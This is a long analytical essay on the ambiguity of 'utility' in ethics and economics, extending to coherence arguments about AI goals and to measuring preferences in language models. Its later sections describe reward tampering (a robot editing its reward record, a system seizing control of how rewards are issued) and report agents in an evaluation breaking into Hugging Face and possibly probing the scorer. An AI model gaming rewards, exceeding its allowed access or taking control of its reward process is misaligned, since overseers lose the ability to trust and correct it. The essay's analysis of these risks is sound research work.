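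Gustafsson and Kowalczyk sketch another argument, which starts from impartiality. Suppose that Ann's utility equals her wellbeing, while Bob's is ten times the square root of his. If Ann has 25 units of wellbeing and Bob has none, their utilities sum to 25. If they swap levels, the sum is 50, although impartiality requires the two outcomes to be equally good. Everyone's utility must therefore depend on wellbeing in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be right for everybody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that risk neutrality is the natural choice because it is symmetrical, giving equal weight to equal gains and losses of wellbeing. They admit it is hard to believe that one attitude to risk is right for everyone. A critic might take that as a reason to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Symmetry is also weak evidence that an attitude to risk is correct.

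Greaves rejects the demand for a further premise. Her defence depends on what "wellbeing" meant to utilitarians before the 1940s, and she considers three possibilities. If the word referred to a quantity that matches vNM utility within each life, Harsanyi proved weighted utilitarianism, provided his premises are true. If it referred to a quantity that does not match, such as a count of the steps between states of happiness, his premises imply that weighted utilitarianism is false. Sen and Weymark would then have understated their case, because Harsanyi would have refuted the view he set out to defend. If the word was indeterminate between several quantities, utilitarianism had no definite content until someone chose one. Harsanyi chose vNM utility, and his theorem shows that utilitarianism is true in that sense.

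She favours the last possibility. She objects to Sen's reliance on introspection, but she also rejects the opposite standard, which Harsanyi seems to apply. On that standard, a quantity has no meaning unless there is a way to measure it. This would exclude legitimate scientific terms such as "mass", which physicists cannot define by a measuring procedure that doesn't also involve force.

Greaves concedes that if people before Harsanyi understood only which lives were better, not by how much, he revised the word instead of making it more precise. She also calls her discussion of which possibility is correct "somewhat inconclusive".

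If only one of the two quantities was well understood, her defence succeeds against the charge that Harsanyi confused two well-understood quantities. It does not help people who want a reason to be indifferent between giving two people 50 units each and giving one of them 100 and the other none, where the units measure something they already care about, such as minutes of pleasure. Harsanyi's premises settle the matter for them only once they have decided how much risk of losing those units a person should accept.

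In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2022, version dated February 2026), Dietrich argues that natural working hypotheses about welfare lead to a measure other than vNM utility. His measure uses only evidence about rankings, such as people's choices or their reports of which situation is better for them, but he claims that it captures the intensity of welfare and that vNM utility does not. If he is right, economists can keep to observable evidence without adopting Harsanyi's scale. Harsanyi's premises would still require a sum of vNM utilities, but this would no longer be a sum of welfare. If vNM utility rises more and more slowly as welfare on Dietrich's measure increases, the premises would support prioritarianism.

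### A child who may become disabled

The dispute over wellbeing and vNM utility also affects an argument against prioritarianism. Derek Parfit, who named the view, assumed that we can compare the sizes of benefits and set aside the "difficult questions" about what makes one larger than another. Otsuka argues in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* that we can't judge prioritarianism without answering them.

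His main example adapts a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent of thirteen-year-old twins must move either to a city or to a suburb. One twin is healthy and would flourish in the suburb. The other will soon have a severe disability and would get better treatment in the city. The healthy twin would gain slightly more from the suburb than the disabled twin would gain from the city. In another version there is only one child, who has an even chance of staying healthy or becoming disabled, and the parent must choose before finding out which. These numbers fit both versions:

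| | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of a healthy child | 64 | 81 |
| Wellbeing of a disabled child | 25 | 9 |
| Average wellbeing | 44.5 | 45 |
| Average of the square roots | 6.5 | 6 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb in both versions, while a prioritarian who takes the square root of each level before averaging chooses the city in both. Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that the prioritarian treats the versions too much alike. When there are two children, the disabled twin has a claim against his luckier sibling, but an only child has no sibling with a competing claim, so they thought it reasonable to do whatever gives him the highest expected utility.

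Broome objects that Otsuka and Voorhoeve's case against prioritarianism assumes that vNM utility measures wellbeing. If the levels of wellbeing in the table are vNM utilities, the suburb is the better prospect for the only child, and a prioritarian parent who chooses the city acts against his interests although nobody else benefits. If the levels are instead on some other scale, and the child's vNM utility is their square root, the city is the better prospect for him. A prioritarian parent who chooses it then does what is best for him, and the objection no longer applies.

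Otsuka acknowledges that he and Voorhoeve had called maximising expected utility reasonable "without argument", and his later paper defends the assumption. He believes that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them, but that ideally rational, self-interested preferences measure how good they are for her. Such preferences satisfy sound axioms of expected utility theory. Anyone who fails to maximise the child's expected utility therefore gives him a prospect that he would rationally reject on his own behalf. To show that this doesn't depend on a parent's special duties, Otsuka replaces the parent with an aunt, who must quickly decide where to transfer the child's parent for work and cannot ask the child what he wants.

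Parfit had tried to soften the contrast between the two versions by giving priority to people with poor prospects as well as those who end up badly off. According to Otsuka, Parfit's revised view still recommends choosing the city for an only child, but gives a weaker reason to do so than it gives for twins. Otsuka himself claims only that the aunt may maximise the child's expected utility, not that she must. He also accepts that the competing claims of two children can change what someone ought to do, so he is not defending utilitarianism.

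A prioritarian can reply that rational choices between gambles reflect both the size of each possible benefit and a reasonable dislike of risk. This makes her view consistent with ex ante Pareto only if her priority for the worse off exactly matches each person's own reasonable dislike of risk. Suppose she gives more priority than that, for example by using the fourth root of wellbeing when people's own utility is the square root. She then scores a certain 16 units of wellbeing at 2 and an even chance of 100 or 0 at about 1.6, so she must call the gamble worse overall. But the gamble's expected utility for the person who takes it is 5, against 4 for the certain 16 units. If it affects nobody else, she is rejecting a prospect that is better for someone and worse for no one.

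### What prioritarians and utilitarians need from a scale

Even if there is a scale of wellbeing independent of gambles, prioritarians need it to have more structure than utilitarians do. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, illustrates this with two equally miserable people, Ann and Bob. We can benefit each of them by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. If a prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of wellbeing, and both people start at 0, the sum is 2 when both benefit and about 1.73 when only Bob does, so it is better to benefit both. If we move the zero down by 100 units, the sums are about 20.10 and 20.15, so it is better to benefit Bob alone. A utilitarian favors benefiting Bob alone wherever we put the zero.

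One natural zero is the level of a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Some lives may contain so much suffering that they fall below this level, and negative numbers have no real square root. Nebel concludes that prioritarians should reject the Atkinson functions, the family that includes the square root. The legal scholar Matthew Adler favours this family partly because changing the unit of wellbeing does not affect its rankings.

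Other prioritarian formulas seem to fail this test. Suppose we add 1 to each person's wellbeing, take the logarithms and add them up. The total is higher when Ann has 0 and Bob has 4 than when they have 1 each. If we measure the same lives in units a tenth of the size, the first pair becomes 0 and 40, the second becomes 10 each, and the ranking reverses. Nebel traces the problem to applying the formula to bare numbers instead of amounts of wellbeing. If the 1 in the formula stands for 1 util, a unit of wellbeing, it must also become 10 when we switch to tenths of a util, just as a metre becomes 10 decimetres, and the ranking then stays the same.

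This gives prioritarians a wider choice of formulas, but only if wellbeing comes in real amounts that don't depend on the unit of measurement. Nebel has since developed a framework that replaces numerical utilities with the properties they represent, so that nobody can mistake a change of unit for a change in someone's wellbeing. Sen's objection also requires real amounts of wellbeing, since it must make sense to say that Ann's wellbeing is 100 when her vNM utility is 10.

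Utilitarians who want a literal sum of wellbeing must also explain what adding wellbeing means. We can add two lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel looks for a similar way to join periods within a life or whole lives, either side by side or one after another. He finds that every proposal commits us to highly controversial claims about what is good. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because its sum only has to rank outcomes correctly. If Ann and Bob each have a utility of 5, their total of 10 helps rank the outcome against others but need not measure an amount of anything.

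## What a rational agent maximises

Critics of Harsanyi's theorem ask for a premise connecting vNM utility with wellbeing. Several popular arguments about rational agents lack a premise of the same kind. We can find where it is missing by replacing each use of "utility" with its definition and checking whether the definition stays the same.

### Selfishness by definition

One argument is that rational people maximise their own utility, that a person's utility is her own good, and that rational people therefore pursue only their own good. The first premise is true if "utility" represents preferences, and the second is true if it means wellbeing, but the conclusion follows only if "utility" refers to the same quantity in both premises.

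Economists also had a reason to assume selfishness that did not depend on the word "utility". *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) begins with Edgeworth's 1881 claim that the "first principle of Economics" is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth considered most people around him "impure" egoists, but he thought the claim was close enough to the truth in war and trade. He wanted to know what would happen if purely selfish people made contracts with each other. In the 1970s, Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn were still asking whether an economy driven by greed could be orderly. Sen points out that an answer to that question can be correct even if nobody is selfish, because selfishness is a premise of the question.

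The argument from "utility" is more ambitious, since it is meant to show that real people are selfish. Sen explains that it depends on a series of definitions. If a man chooses one thing and rejects another, the economist says he prefers the first and gives it a higher number, called his personal utility. As long as his choices are consistent, he will maximise his own utility, whether he is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen notes that Joseph Butler was already arguing against the idea in sermons he published in 1726.

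An altruist can satisfy every vNM axiom. Suppose Dana has £1,000 and cares only about how many children recover from malaria. She could spend the money on a holiday, give it to a clinic that will certainly cure ten children, or fund a project with a 30 percent chance of curing forty and a 70 percent chance of curing none. If her vNM utility for an outcome is the number of children cured, the three options have expected utilities of 0, 10 and 12, so she funds the project. Her choices satisfy the axioms because any ranking of prospects by expected utility does. Her own health, wealth and pleasure don't affect her vNM utility.

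To make the argument valid, we would have to add the premise that people prefer only what is better for themselves. That premise is a claim about human psychology that needs its own evidence, and the medical students who gave weight to their partners' wishes are evidence against it. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) traces the mistake to an ambiguity in the phrase "her own goals". Dana's goal is her own in the sense that she has it, but it is a goal for other people's children.

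A defender could reply that Dana helps the children because helping makes her feel good. Sen called concern for others "sympathy" when it directly affects a person's own welfare, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. He considered actions based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, and contrasted them with actions based on commitment, where the person's own welfare is not the reason for acting. Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that even sympathetic people need not be aiming at their own welfare. Someone can expect to feel better after helping without that being their reason to help.

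We could find out which is true of Dana by offering her a pill that would make her just as happy without curing anyone. If she turns it down, she was not doing it for the feeling. People who would die to save their families sometimes say they could not live with the guilt of doing otherwise, but few would let their families die if they were guaranteed to feel no guilt.

The definitions also make it easy to mistake evidence of consistency for evidence of selfishness. Sen predicted that if economists were polled, some would say the theory of rational behaviour was irrefutable, some that it had survived every test so far, and some that it was plainly false. The three groups may have different theories in mind. Nobody can refute the claim that people maximise some function if we may redescribe their options after every choice. The claim that people choose consistently among options described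 in advance can be tested. The claim that they always choose what is best for themselves is false if even one person is like Dana.

Sen objected to giving a person a single preference ordering and expecting it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Dana needs them to explain that the holiday would be better for her but she prefers to fund the project.

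### People who care about each other

If a person's utility can reflect her concern for others, adding up utilities may seem to count some people more than once. Suppose a husband assigns 10 to his own happy life and 11 to his wife's, and she assigns 10 to her own and 11 to his. If both live happily, their utilities add up to 42. Four people who care about nobody else and each assign 10 to their own happy life add up to only 40. If we could save either the couple or the four, maximising the total would mean saving the couple.

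If these numbers are vNM utilities derived separately from each person's choices, they have no common unit, so the comparison is meaningless. So the example can't show that adding vNM utilities favours couples.

Another reply is that a utility function assigns numbers to whole outcomes, not to their separate parts. The husband and wife should therefore each give a single number to the outcome in which both live happily. This is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem. If each gives that outcome 21, and we somehow have a common unit, the total is still 42.

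Whether there is a problem depends on what the common unit measures. Suppose we can save either a family of five or 24 people who live alone. Each life would be equally good for the person living it. Each family member wants the other four to survive as strongly as they want to survive themselves. Each person who lives alone wants only their own survival, and wants it just as strongly.

| What we add up | Family of five | 24 people who live alone |
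|---|---|---|
| How good each life is for the person living it | 5 | 24 |
| How far each person's preferences are satisfied, counting all of them | 25 | 24 |
| How far each person's preferences about their own life are satisfied | 5 | 24 |

In the first row, if the mother is happier because the son she loves is alive, we should add her extra happiness to the total. This does not count his life twice, because his happiness and hers are different experiences. The argument therefore fails against a utilitarian who adds up pleasure.

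The worry does apply to someone who believes that satisfying any preference makes a person better off and who adds up the results. On that view, saving five people who love each other is better than saving 24 people who do not love anyone. This isn't strictly double-counting either, because five people want the son to live and we count each of their preferences once, as we would count five votes for a new park. People object to the idea that his life matters more because more people want him to live. The argument needs their moral judgement as a premise, and a preference-satisfaction theorist could reject it.

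She would find it harder to accept that kindness can put a person at a disadvantage. Suppose Ann cares half as much about a benefit to Bob as about an equal benefit to herself, while Bob cares only about himself. If *a* and *b* are the benefits to Ann and Bob, their combined preference satisfaction is

(*a* + ½*b*) + *b* = *a* + 1½*b*

If only one of them can have the benefit, Bob should get it, because Ann is kind and he is not. Scaling both people's numbers to the same range makes this worse. When each can get a benefit of 1, Ann's numbers run from 0 to 1½, so we have to shrink them by a third. The benefit then counts for about 0.67 if Ann gets it and 1.33 if Bob does.

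The example also shows why it matters that Greaves and others restate Harsanyi's theorem in terms of what is good for each person. Harsanyi applied the theorem to preferences. If we do the same and give Ann and Bob equal weights, Ann's concern for Bob counts in Bob's favour.

A theorist can avoid these results by counting only preferences about a person's own life, though the boundary is hard to draw. Adding up pleasure avoids the need to draw it but has other problems. Suppose a man is about to be tortured, and we could secretly have his wife tortured instead. If she bears pain better than he does, the exchange would reduce total suffering, but both of them would object to it.

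### Possible futures and actual people

A different argument tries to derive a moral theory from the fact that expected utility is an average. Average utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing per person. Goetz (2009), in *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that someone who maximises expected utility does not care whether utility is spread evenly over her possible futures. An even chance of 10 or 0 utility is as good for her as 5 for certain. Likewise, an average utilitarian considers giving one person 10 and another 0 as good as giving each 5. Goetz concludes that if the vNM axioms are right for possible futures, they are probably right for people too, so we should either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

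The word "utility" changes its meaning when the argument moves from futures to people. For futures, a certain 5 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 0 because of how we assign von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. But when the argument is about two people, the numbers have to measure how well off each of them is, and it doesn't follow from any definition that an unequal distribution is as good as an equal one.

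An agent can also maximise expected utility while caring about equality. Suppose an official's vNM utility for an outcome is the total wellbeing of two people minus the gap between them. She gives 10 to the outcome where each person has 5, and 0 to the outcome where one has 10 and the other has nothing. She ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of these numbers, so she satisfies all four axioms, but she is not an average utilitarian.

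Goetz anticipated this reply. He agreed that the theorem does not determine how the official should evaluate a single outcome. But he claimed that averaging over futures and averaging over people are the same kind of ethical decision, so anyone who averages in one case should average in the other. This argument by analogy depends on whether the axioms are as plausible for people as for futures.

A reader of the post identified independence as the axiom that causes trouble. Applied to people, it means that if one group's situation is better than another's, it remains better when we add the same extra people to both. Someone who wants to minimise the gap between the best-off and the worst-off will disagree. She ranks two people at 5 each above two people at 8 and 10. If we add a person at 9 to both groups, the gap becomes 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so her ranking reverses.

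The independence axiom allows a person to dislike variation in her income, or even in her wellbeing, and rules out only a dislike of variation in her vNM utility. This is a reply to other readers, who suspected that the axiom begs the same question about risk because it seems reasonable to want less variation in one's possible outcomes. The usual defence of the axiom is also weaker when it is applied to different people rather than to possible futures. If a coin lands heads, the tails outcome never happens, so it seems irrelevant to how good heads is. But when one person has 10 and another has 0, both exist, and each can compare their life with the other's.

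In Goetz's own example, Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home and never remember who got what the day before. Every day there is one balloon to give away, and Veronica enjoys balloons slightly more than Betty does. Goetz argued that someone who maximises expected utility has to give the balloon to Veronica every day, and cannot prefer a policy of giving it to her with a probability of 80 percent.

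He is right about a single balloon if the official cares only about who ends up with it. If giving it to Veronica is better than giving it to Betty, no lottery between them can be better still. But his conclusion about every day also assumes that the value of today's balloon doesn't depend on who got the others. Suppose each balloon gives Veronica 1.1 units of pleasure and Betty 1, and an official's utility for ten days is the square root of Veronica's total plus the square root of Betty's. The official's utility is about 3.3 if Veronica gets all ten balloons and about 4.6 if each woman gets five. The official therefore shares the balloons equally, without using a lottery or violating any axiom.

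The argument also cannot favour average utilitarianism over the total view, because it concerns a fixed number of people, two. When the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest average wellbeing also has the highest total. The two theories disagree when populations differ in size. An average utilitarian prefers one person with a wellbeing of 11 to a million people with a wellbeing of 10 each, although the total is far lower. Possible futures have no equivalent of population size, because their probabilities always add up to 1.

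Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, which provides a better link between averaging over futures and averaging over people. If the morally best outcome is the one this observer would choose, then averaging over people is averaging over the observer's possible futures. That premise is controversial, and Goetz's argument does not include it. Even with it, the result is an average of vNM utilities, and John Weymark's objection also applies here, because we would still need a reason to think that these utilities measure wellbeing.

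### From avoiding losses to having a goal

Some researchers have used expected utility theory to predict how advanced AI will behave. Their argument begins with an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has what it started with and is three pence poorer.

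Coherence arguments generalise this example. They are meant to show that an agent will expose itself to sure losses unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A highly capable AI system would presumably avoid such losses, or at least any that humans could spot, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser. According to the argument, it will therefore pursue a goal. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes goal-directed systems as ones that consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace explains that this would be alarming because a system that is better than us at achieving its goals is a serious danger if its goals differ from ours.

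The meaning of "utility" changes just before the conclusion. The coherence argument shows that a function fits the system's behaviour, but the prediction of danger is about a goal that guides that behaviour. The two could be the same, but we need a further premise to show that they are.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed how large the gap is. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, considers a robot that does nothing but twitch. A history is a complete record of what the robot has observed and done so far. For each history *h* and each action *a* that it might take next, let

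*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the robot can twitch left or right, and twitches left, right, left. It scores 1 at each step, for a total of 3. Any other sequence of three twitches scores at most 2, so the robot maximises *U*. Any other robot would also maximise a function built in the same way from its own behaviour. A simpler function gives 1 to the whole history that actually occurs and 0 to every other history.

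We can't use the coherence argument to show that the robot is making a mistake. If we offer it a profitable trade, it twitches, because twitching has the highest utility under its function. Shah gives two more examples: an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A, and one that follows a long list of randomly generated instructions. Both maximise a utility function, but neither seems to be trying to achieve anything.

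The construction works because *U* can depend on every detail of a history. A loop of trades is a loss only if the agent cares about what it has at the end. A traveller who pays an airline to fly her around the world ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not cheated her, because she wanted the journey. An agent that trades from apple to cherry to banana and back to apple might likewise value the sequence of swaps.

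The vNM theorem does not close this gap. It gives a way to rank gambles if we have preferences over outcomes that satisfy the axioms. If the outcomes are complete histories, and we know only which history an agent brought about, we can always say that the agent preferred that history.

Shah denies only that we can infer a goal from the bare fact that a system is intelligent. A system could even predict the world very accurately without using its predictions to decide what to do. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but this follows from facts about people rather than from a theorem. He accepts that a system which contains an explicit utility function and chooses actions to maximise it would probably pursue a goal, because the function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the system, and simple functions tend to describe goals. He also leaves open whether people are likely to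 build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

The same mistake affects the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, we could make it slightly wrong by giving 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, and this error would do little harm. The frightening cases involve a system that pursues a goal from which its designers left out something important. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, likewise assumes that the systems have goals, so it cannot be used to show that they do.

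### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Shah accepted that agents which avoid sure losses look like expected utility maximisers, but denied that this tells us much. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the point Shah accepted. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley quotes several versions of the claim that a system must either act like an expected utility maximiser or throw away resources, and denies that any theorem establishes it. The vNM theorem, for example, takes completeness as an axiom, so it does not prove that an agent with incomplete preferences will suffer a loss.

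Suppose an artificial agent prefers a violin and £1 to the violin alone, but has no preference between a painting and either of these. This lack of preference is not indifference, because if the agent valued the painting and the violin equally, it would prefer the violin and £1 to the painting. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the painting a higher, lower or equal number to the violin, and none of these fits.

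Such an agent can avoid being exploited, without filling the gap in its preferences, by never accepting anything that it ranks below something it has already given up. Suppose it starts with the violin and £1, and trades both for the painting because it has no reason to refuse. Without the rule, it could then trade the painting for the violin alone and end up £1 poorer. With the rule, it refuses the second trade and keeps the painting, because it ranks the violin alone below the violin and £1 that it gave up.

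After the first swap, the agent behaves as if it preferred the painting to the violin, but if it had started with the painting, it might have accepted the violin. No function of what the agent ends up with can explain both choices. A function of its whole trading history could, but Shah's construction provides such a function for any behaviour, so we can't infer anything about the agent's goals from the existence of one.

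### Reasons to expect goals anyway

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Those who still expect advanced AI to pursue goals therefore need a further assumption, such as a restriction on what the utility function can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on the state of the world at the end of the day, such as where the parcels in a warehouse are and how much charge a robot has left. A robot that carries a parcel around in a circle then ends the day with the parcel in the same place and less charge. If the robot prefers having more charge, it has wasted some, and we can no longer justify the trip by assigning utility to the journey itself.

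The restriction makes the coherence argument informative, but it also assumes much of what the argument was meant to prove. We suppose that the system cares about outcomes, then conclude that it will pursue them efficiently. Shah sees no reason to assume that the system cares about outcomes, and also thinks that functions of this kind cannot capture everything people care about. For example, someone may care whether she won a game honestly, which a photograph of the final score would not show.

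Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. To write down the twitching robot's utility function, we first have to list everything the robot would do, so we learn nothing from the function that isn't already in the list. For a chess program, the goal "win the game" is far shorter than a list of its moves in every position, and it helps us predict moves we have never seen.

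Physical limits are one reason to favour simple explanations of an agent's behaviour. An agent with ten possible actions at each of a hundred steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine can store a separate instruction for each. Real systems must use shorter rules, but a short rule need not describe a goal. "Choose the action whose name begins with A" is short, and a utility function that rewards obeying it is no shorter. We have evidence of a goal only when describing what the system is trying to achieve is simpler than describing what it does.

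Grace argues that coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. If some of a system's preferences about the world conflict, it can get more of what it prefers by resolving the conflict. This is plausible for a system that starts with some interest in outcomes and can change itself. The argument does not apply to the twitching robot, because it has no preferences about the world.

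The strongest reason to expect AI systems to have goals is how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, the training process scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, training will tend to remove behaviour that repeats itself without progress or wastes effort. This supplies the missing premise about outcomes without a theorem. The prediction then depends on the kind of training, and it leaves open which outcomes the system will pursue.

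### Intentions, rewards and learned goals

For a system trained in this way, "utility function" could refer to the objective its designers intend, the reward they use in training, the goal the trained system pursues, or a function that merely fits its behaviour. Suppose a company wants a robot to bring parcels to customers' doors. It can't easily check every delivery, so it puts a scanner beside each door and gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever a parcel passes it. After training, the robot delivers every parcel.

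The robot's behaviour so far fits several goals. We can tell them apart by changing its circumstances:

| What the robot pursues | During training | When there is also a scanner in the van | When it can edit its own reward record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels at doors | Delivers every parcel | Still delivers them | Leaves the record alone |
| Scanned parcels | Delivers every parcel | Scans them in the van | Leaves the record alone |
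| A high reward | Delivers every parcel | Scans them in the van if that earns a reward | Edits the record |

All three robots earn the same reward in training, so we cannot tell from the reward which one the company has built. Only the first has the goal the company intended. We can also write a 0-or-1 function for each robot that fits everything it does in every column but explains none of it.

Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguishes reward from the goal of a trained system, and Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) develops the point. Turner argues that reward changes a system by strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. The system need not represent reward, let alone want it, just as the robot that pursues parcels at doors need not represent its reward record. The fact that training rewarded a behaviour therefore doesn't show that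 the system wants reward, since it may have learned to pursue something that accompanied reward in training.

The distinction between reward and utility does not rule out systems that learn to pursue reward itself. A robot that understood how its training worked could earn high rewards by aiming at them. Shah likewise treats reward maximisation as a separate problem from having a utility function. A system that maximises the sum of its rewards, however it obtains them, has a reason to seize control of the process that issues them.

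Shah connects this danger to the question of which standard a system uses to evaluate a change to itself. Suppose the robot could rewrite its scoring rule so that every second counts as a million deliveries. The change would be an enormous success by the new rule but worthless by the old one, because no more parcels would reach their doors. Shah cites Daniel Dewey's argument in *Learning What to Value* that the problem disappears if the system evaluates the change by the standard it has before making it. This works only if the old standard is about parcels. If the robot already values only the number in its record, it will still approve the change.

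In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one defender of the coherence argument has cited the attack as an example of what training for results produces. The attack is good evidence that these agents could pursue an outcome over many steps, and a twitching robot is clearly a poor model of them. But it doesn't show that coherence alone would have made them do so, since their developers had trained them to complete tasks.

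The break-in doesn't settle what the agents were pursuing either. Even if they had wanted to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, that would be only weak evidence that they wanted reward. The score in an evaluation is not the same as the reward in training, and an agent might study the scorer because it wants a high score or to learn what the task requires. Researchers could separate these explanations by convincing similar agents that nobody will record the score. An agent that wants to complete the task would then still have a reason to continue, but an agent that wants only a high score would not.

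## Utilities measured in and learned by language models

Researchers can ask a language model which outcome it would prefer in each of thousands of pairs, then look for a utility function in its answers, as economists do with a shopper's purchases. Developers also collect people's choices and use them to train models. Both practices turn choices into numbers, and it is easy to infer more from the numbers than the choices support.

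### Fitting a ranking to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times in each order, because some models favour a particular letter. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, by default about 9,000, and concentrated on outcomes that earlier answers had placed close together.

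The first test was whether the models' choices were circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three outcomes give three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, two of which are circular, so a model that chose at random would produce a circular pattern a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome and used the utilities to predict answers they had held back. The predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and 50.3 percent of the time for a simulated chooser that tossed a coin. The utilities generally fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

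These results support the claim that a single ranking accounts for most of a large model's answers, which is utility in the sense of an index of preference. This is a discovery, since nothing guaranteed that such a ranking would exist. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that the models have value systems of their own and do not merely repeat scattered biases from their training text. But human writing is fairly consistent about whether a fall in poverty is better than a kayak, so a model could learn the ranking from that writing. The researchers themselves suggest that overlapping training text explains why the utilities of larger models resemble one another. A functionalist might not mind where the ranking came from, provided that it now guides what the model does.

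The forced choice also affects how complete the ranking looks. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They conclude that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent, and they show that averaging over the two orders makes the utilities predict much better.

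Averaging over the two orders removes a bias unrelated to cars or money. But an even split between the orders could mean either that the model is indifferent or that it has no preference, like the agent that could not rank a painting against a violin. Small changes to the sum could help us tell which. If GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money in both orders at $3,100. If it kept answering "A" at every sum from $2,500 to $3,500, a gap in its preferences would be the better explanation, and no single utility for the car would be correct.

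### A scale made from inconsistent answers

Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The model chooses *x* over *y* whenever the draw for *x* is higher, which happens with probability

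P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, falls below *z*. If every outcome has a variance of ½, the square root is 1 and we can read the gap in utility straight from how often the model makes each choice:

| Gap between the means | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
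| How often the model chooses the better outcome | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |

A gap of 1 therefore means that the model chooses the higher-utility option 84 percent of the time. The unit comes from how inconsistently the model chooses, much as Allais's unit came from the smallest difference a person can notice.

Now suppose that a model always chooses coffee over tea and tea over water. Means of 6, 3 and 0 fit its answers almost perfectly, but so do 100, 3 and 0, because Φ is practically 1 for any gap of 3 or more. Perfectly consistent choices therefore reveal only the model's ranking of the drinks. Researchers can partly get around this by adding drinks that rank between coffee and tea until the model's choices between neighbouring drinks become inconsistent, and then adding up the small gaps. Using five hundred outcomes helps for the same reason. But the method still requires some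 inconsistent choices, and larger models make fewer of them.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues explain that they use "utility" in its decision-theoretic sense and that the numbers are unique only up to monotonic transformations, which are changes that preserve order. They add that utilities place likes and dislikes in a space where we can analyse distances. Those distances depend on the extra assumption that random variation in a model's preferences follows a bell curve. The order alone can't determine them, since we could raise coffee's 6 to 100 without changing the order. A different curve would produce slightly different distances from the same answers.

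We also shouldn't assume that more is at stake when a model chooses more consistently. People reliably choose £6 over £5 although the difference hardly matters to them, and they hesitate between two careers although the choice matters a great deal.

### Testing the scale with gambles

The vNM method would fix the distances by offering gambles instead. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their scale, built from choices between outcomes, also fits choices between gambles. They had the models compare gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other options, and fitted a utility to each gamble as a whole. They then compared this utility with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities.

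Suppose that winning nothing has a mean utility of 0, that $100 has a mean of 1, and that all the variances are ½. A lottery with equal chances of the two should then have a mean of 0.5, so the model should choose the lottery over nothing 69 percent of the time, and $100 over the lottery just as often. If the lottery's fitted utility is 0.8 instead, the scale fails the test, even though it still ranks the three options correctly.

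The average error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the error and scores on a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68, in a second test where the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. One comparison in that test was between the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" and an average over individual candidates. The second test matters because a model trained on economics textbooks might handle stated probabilities by doing the arithmetic.

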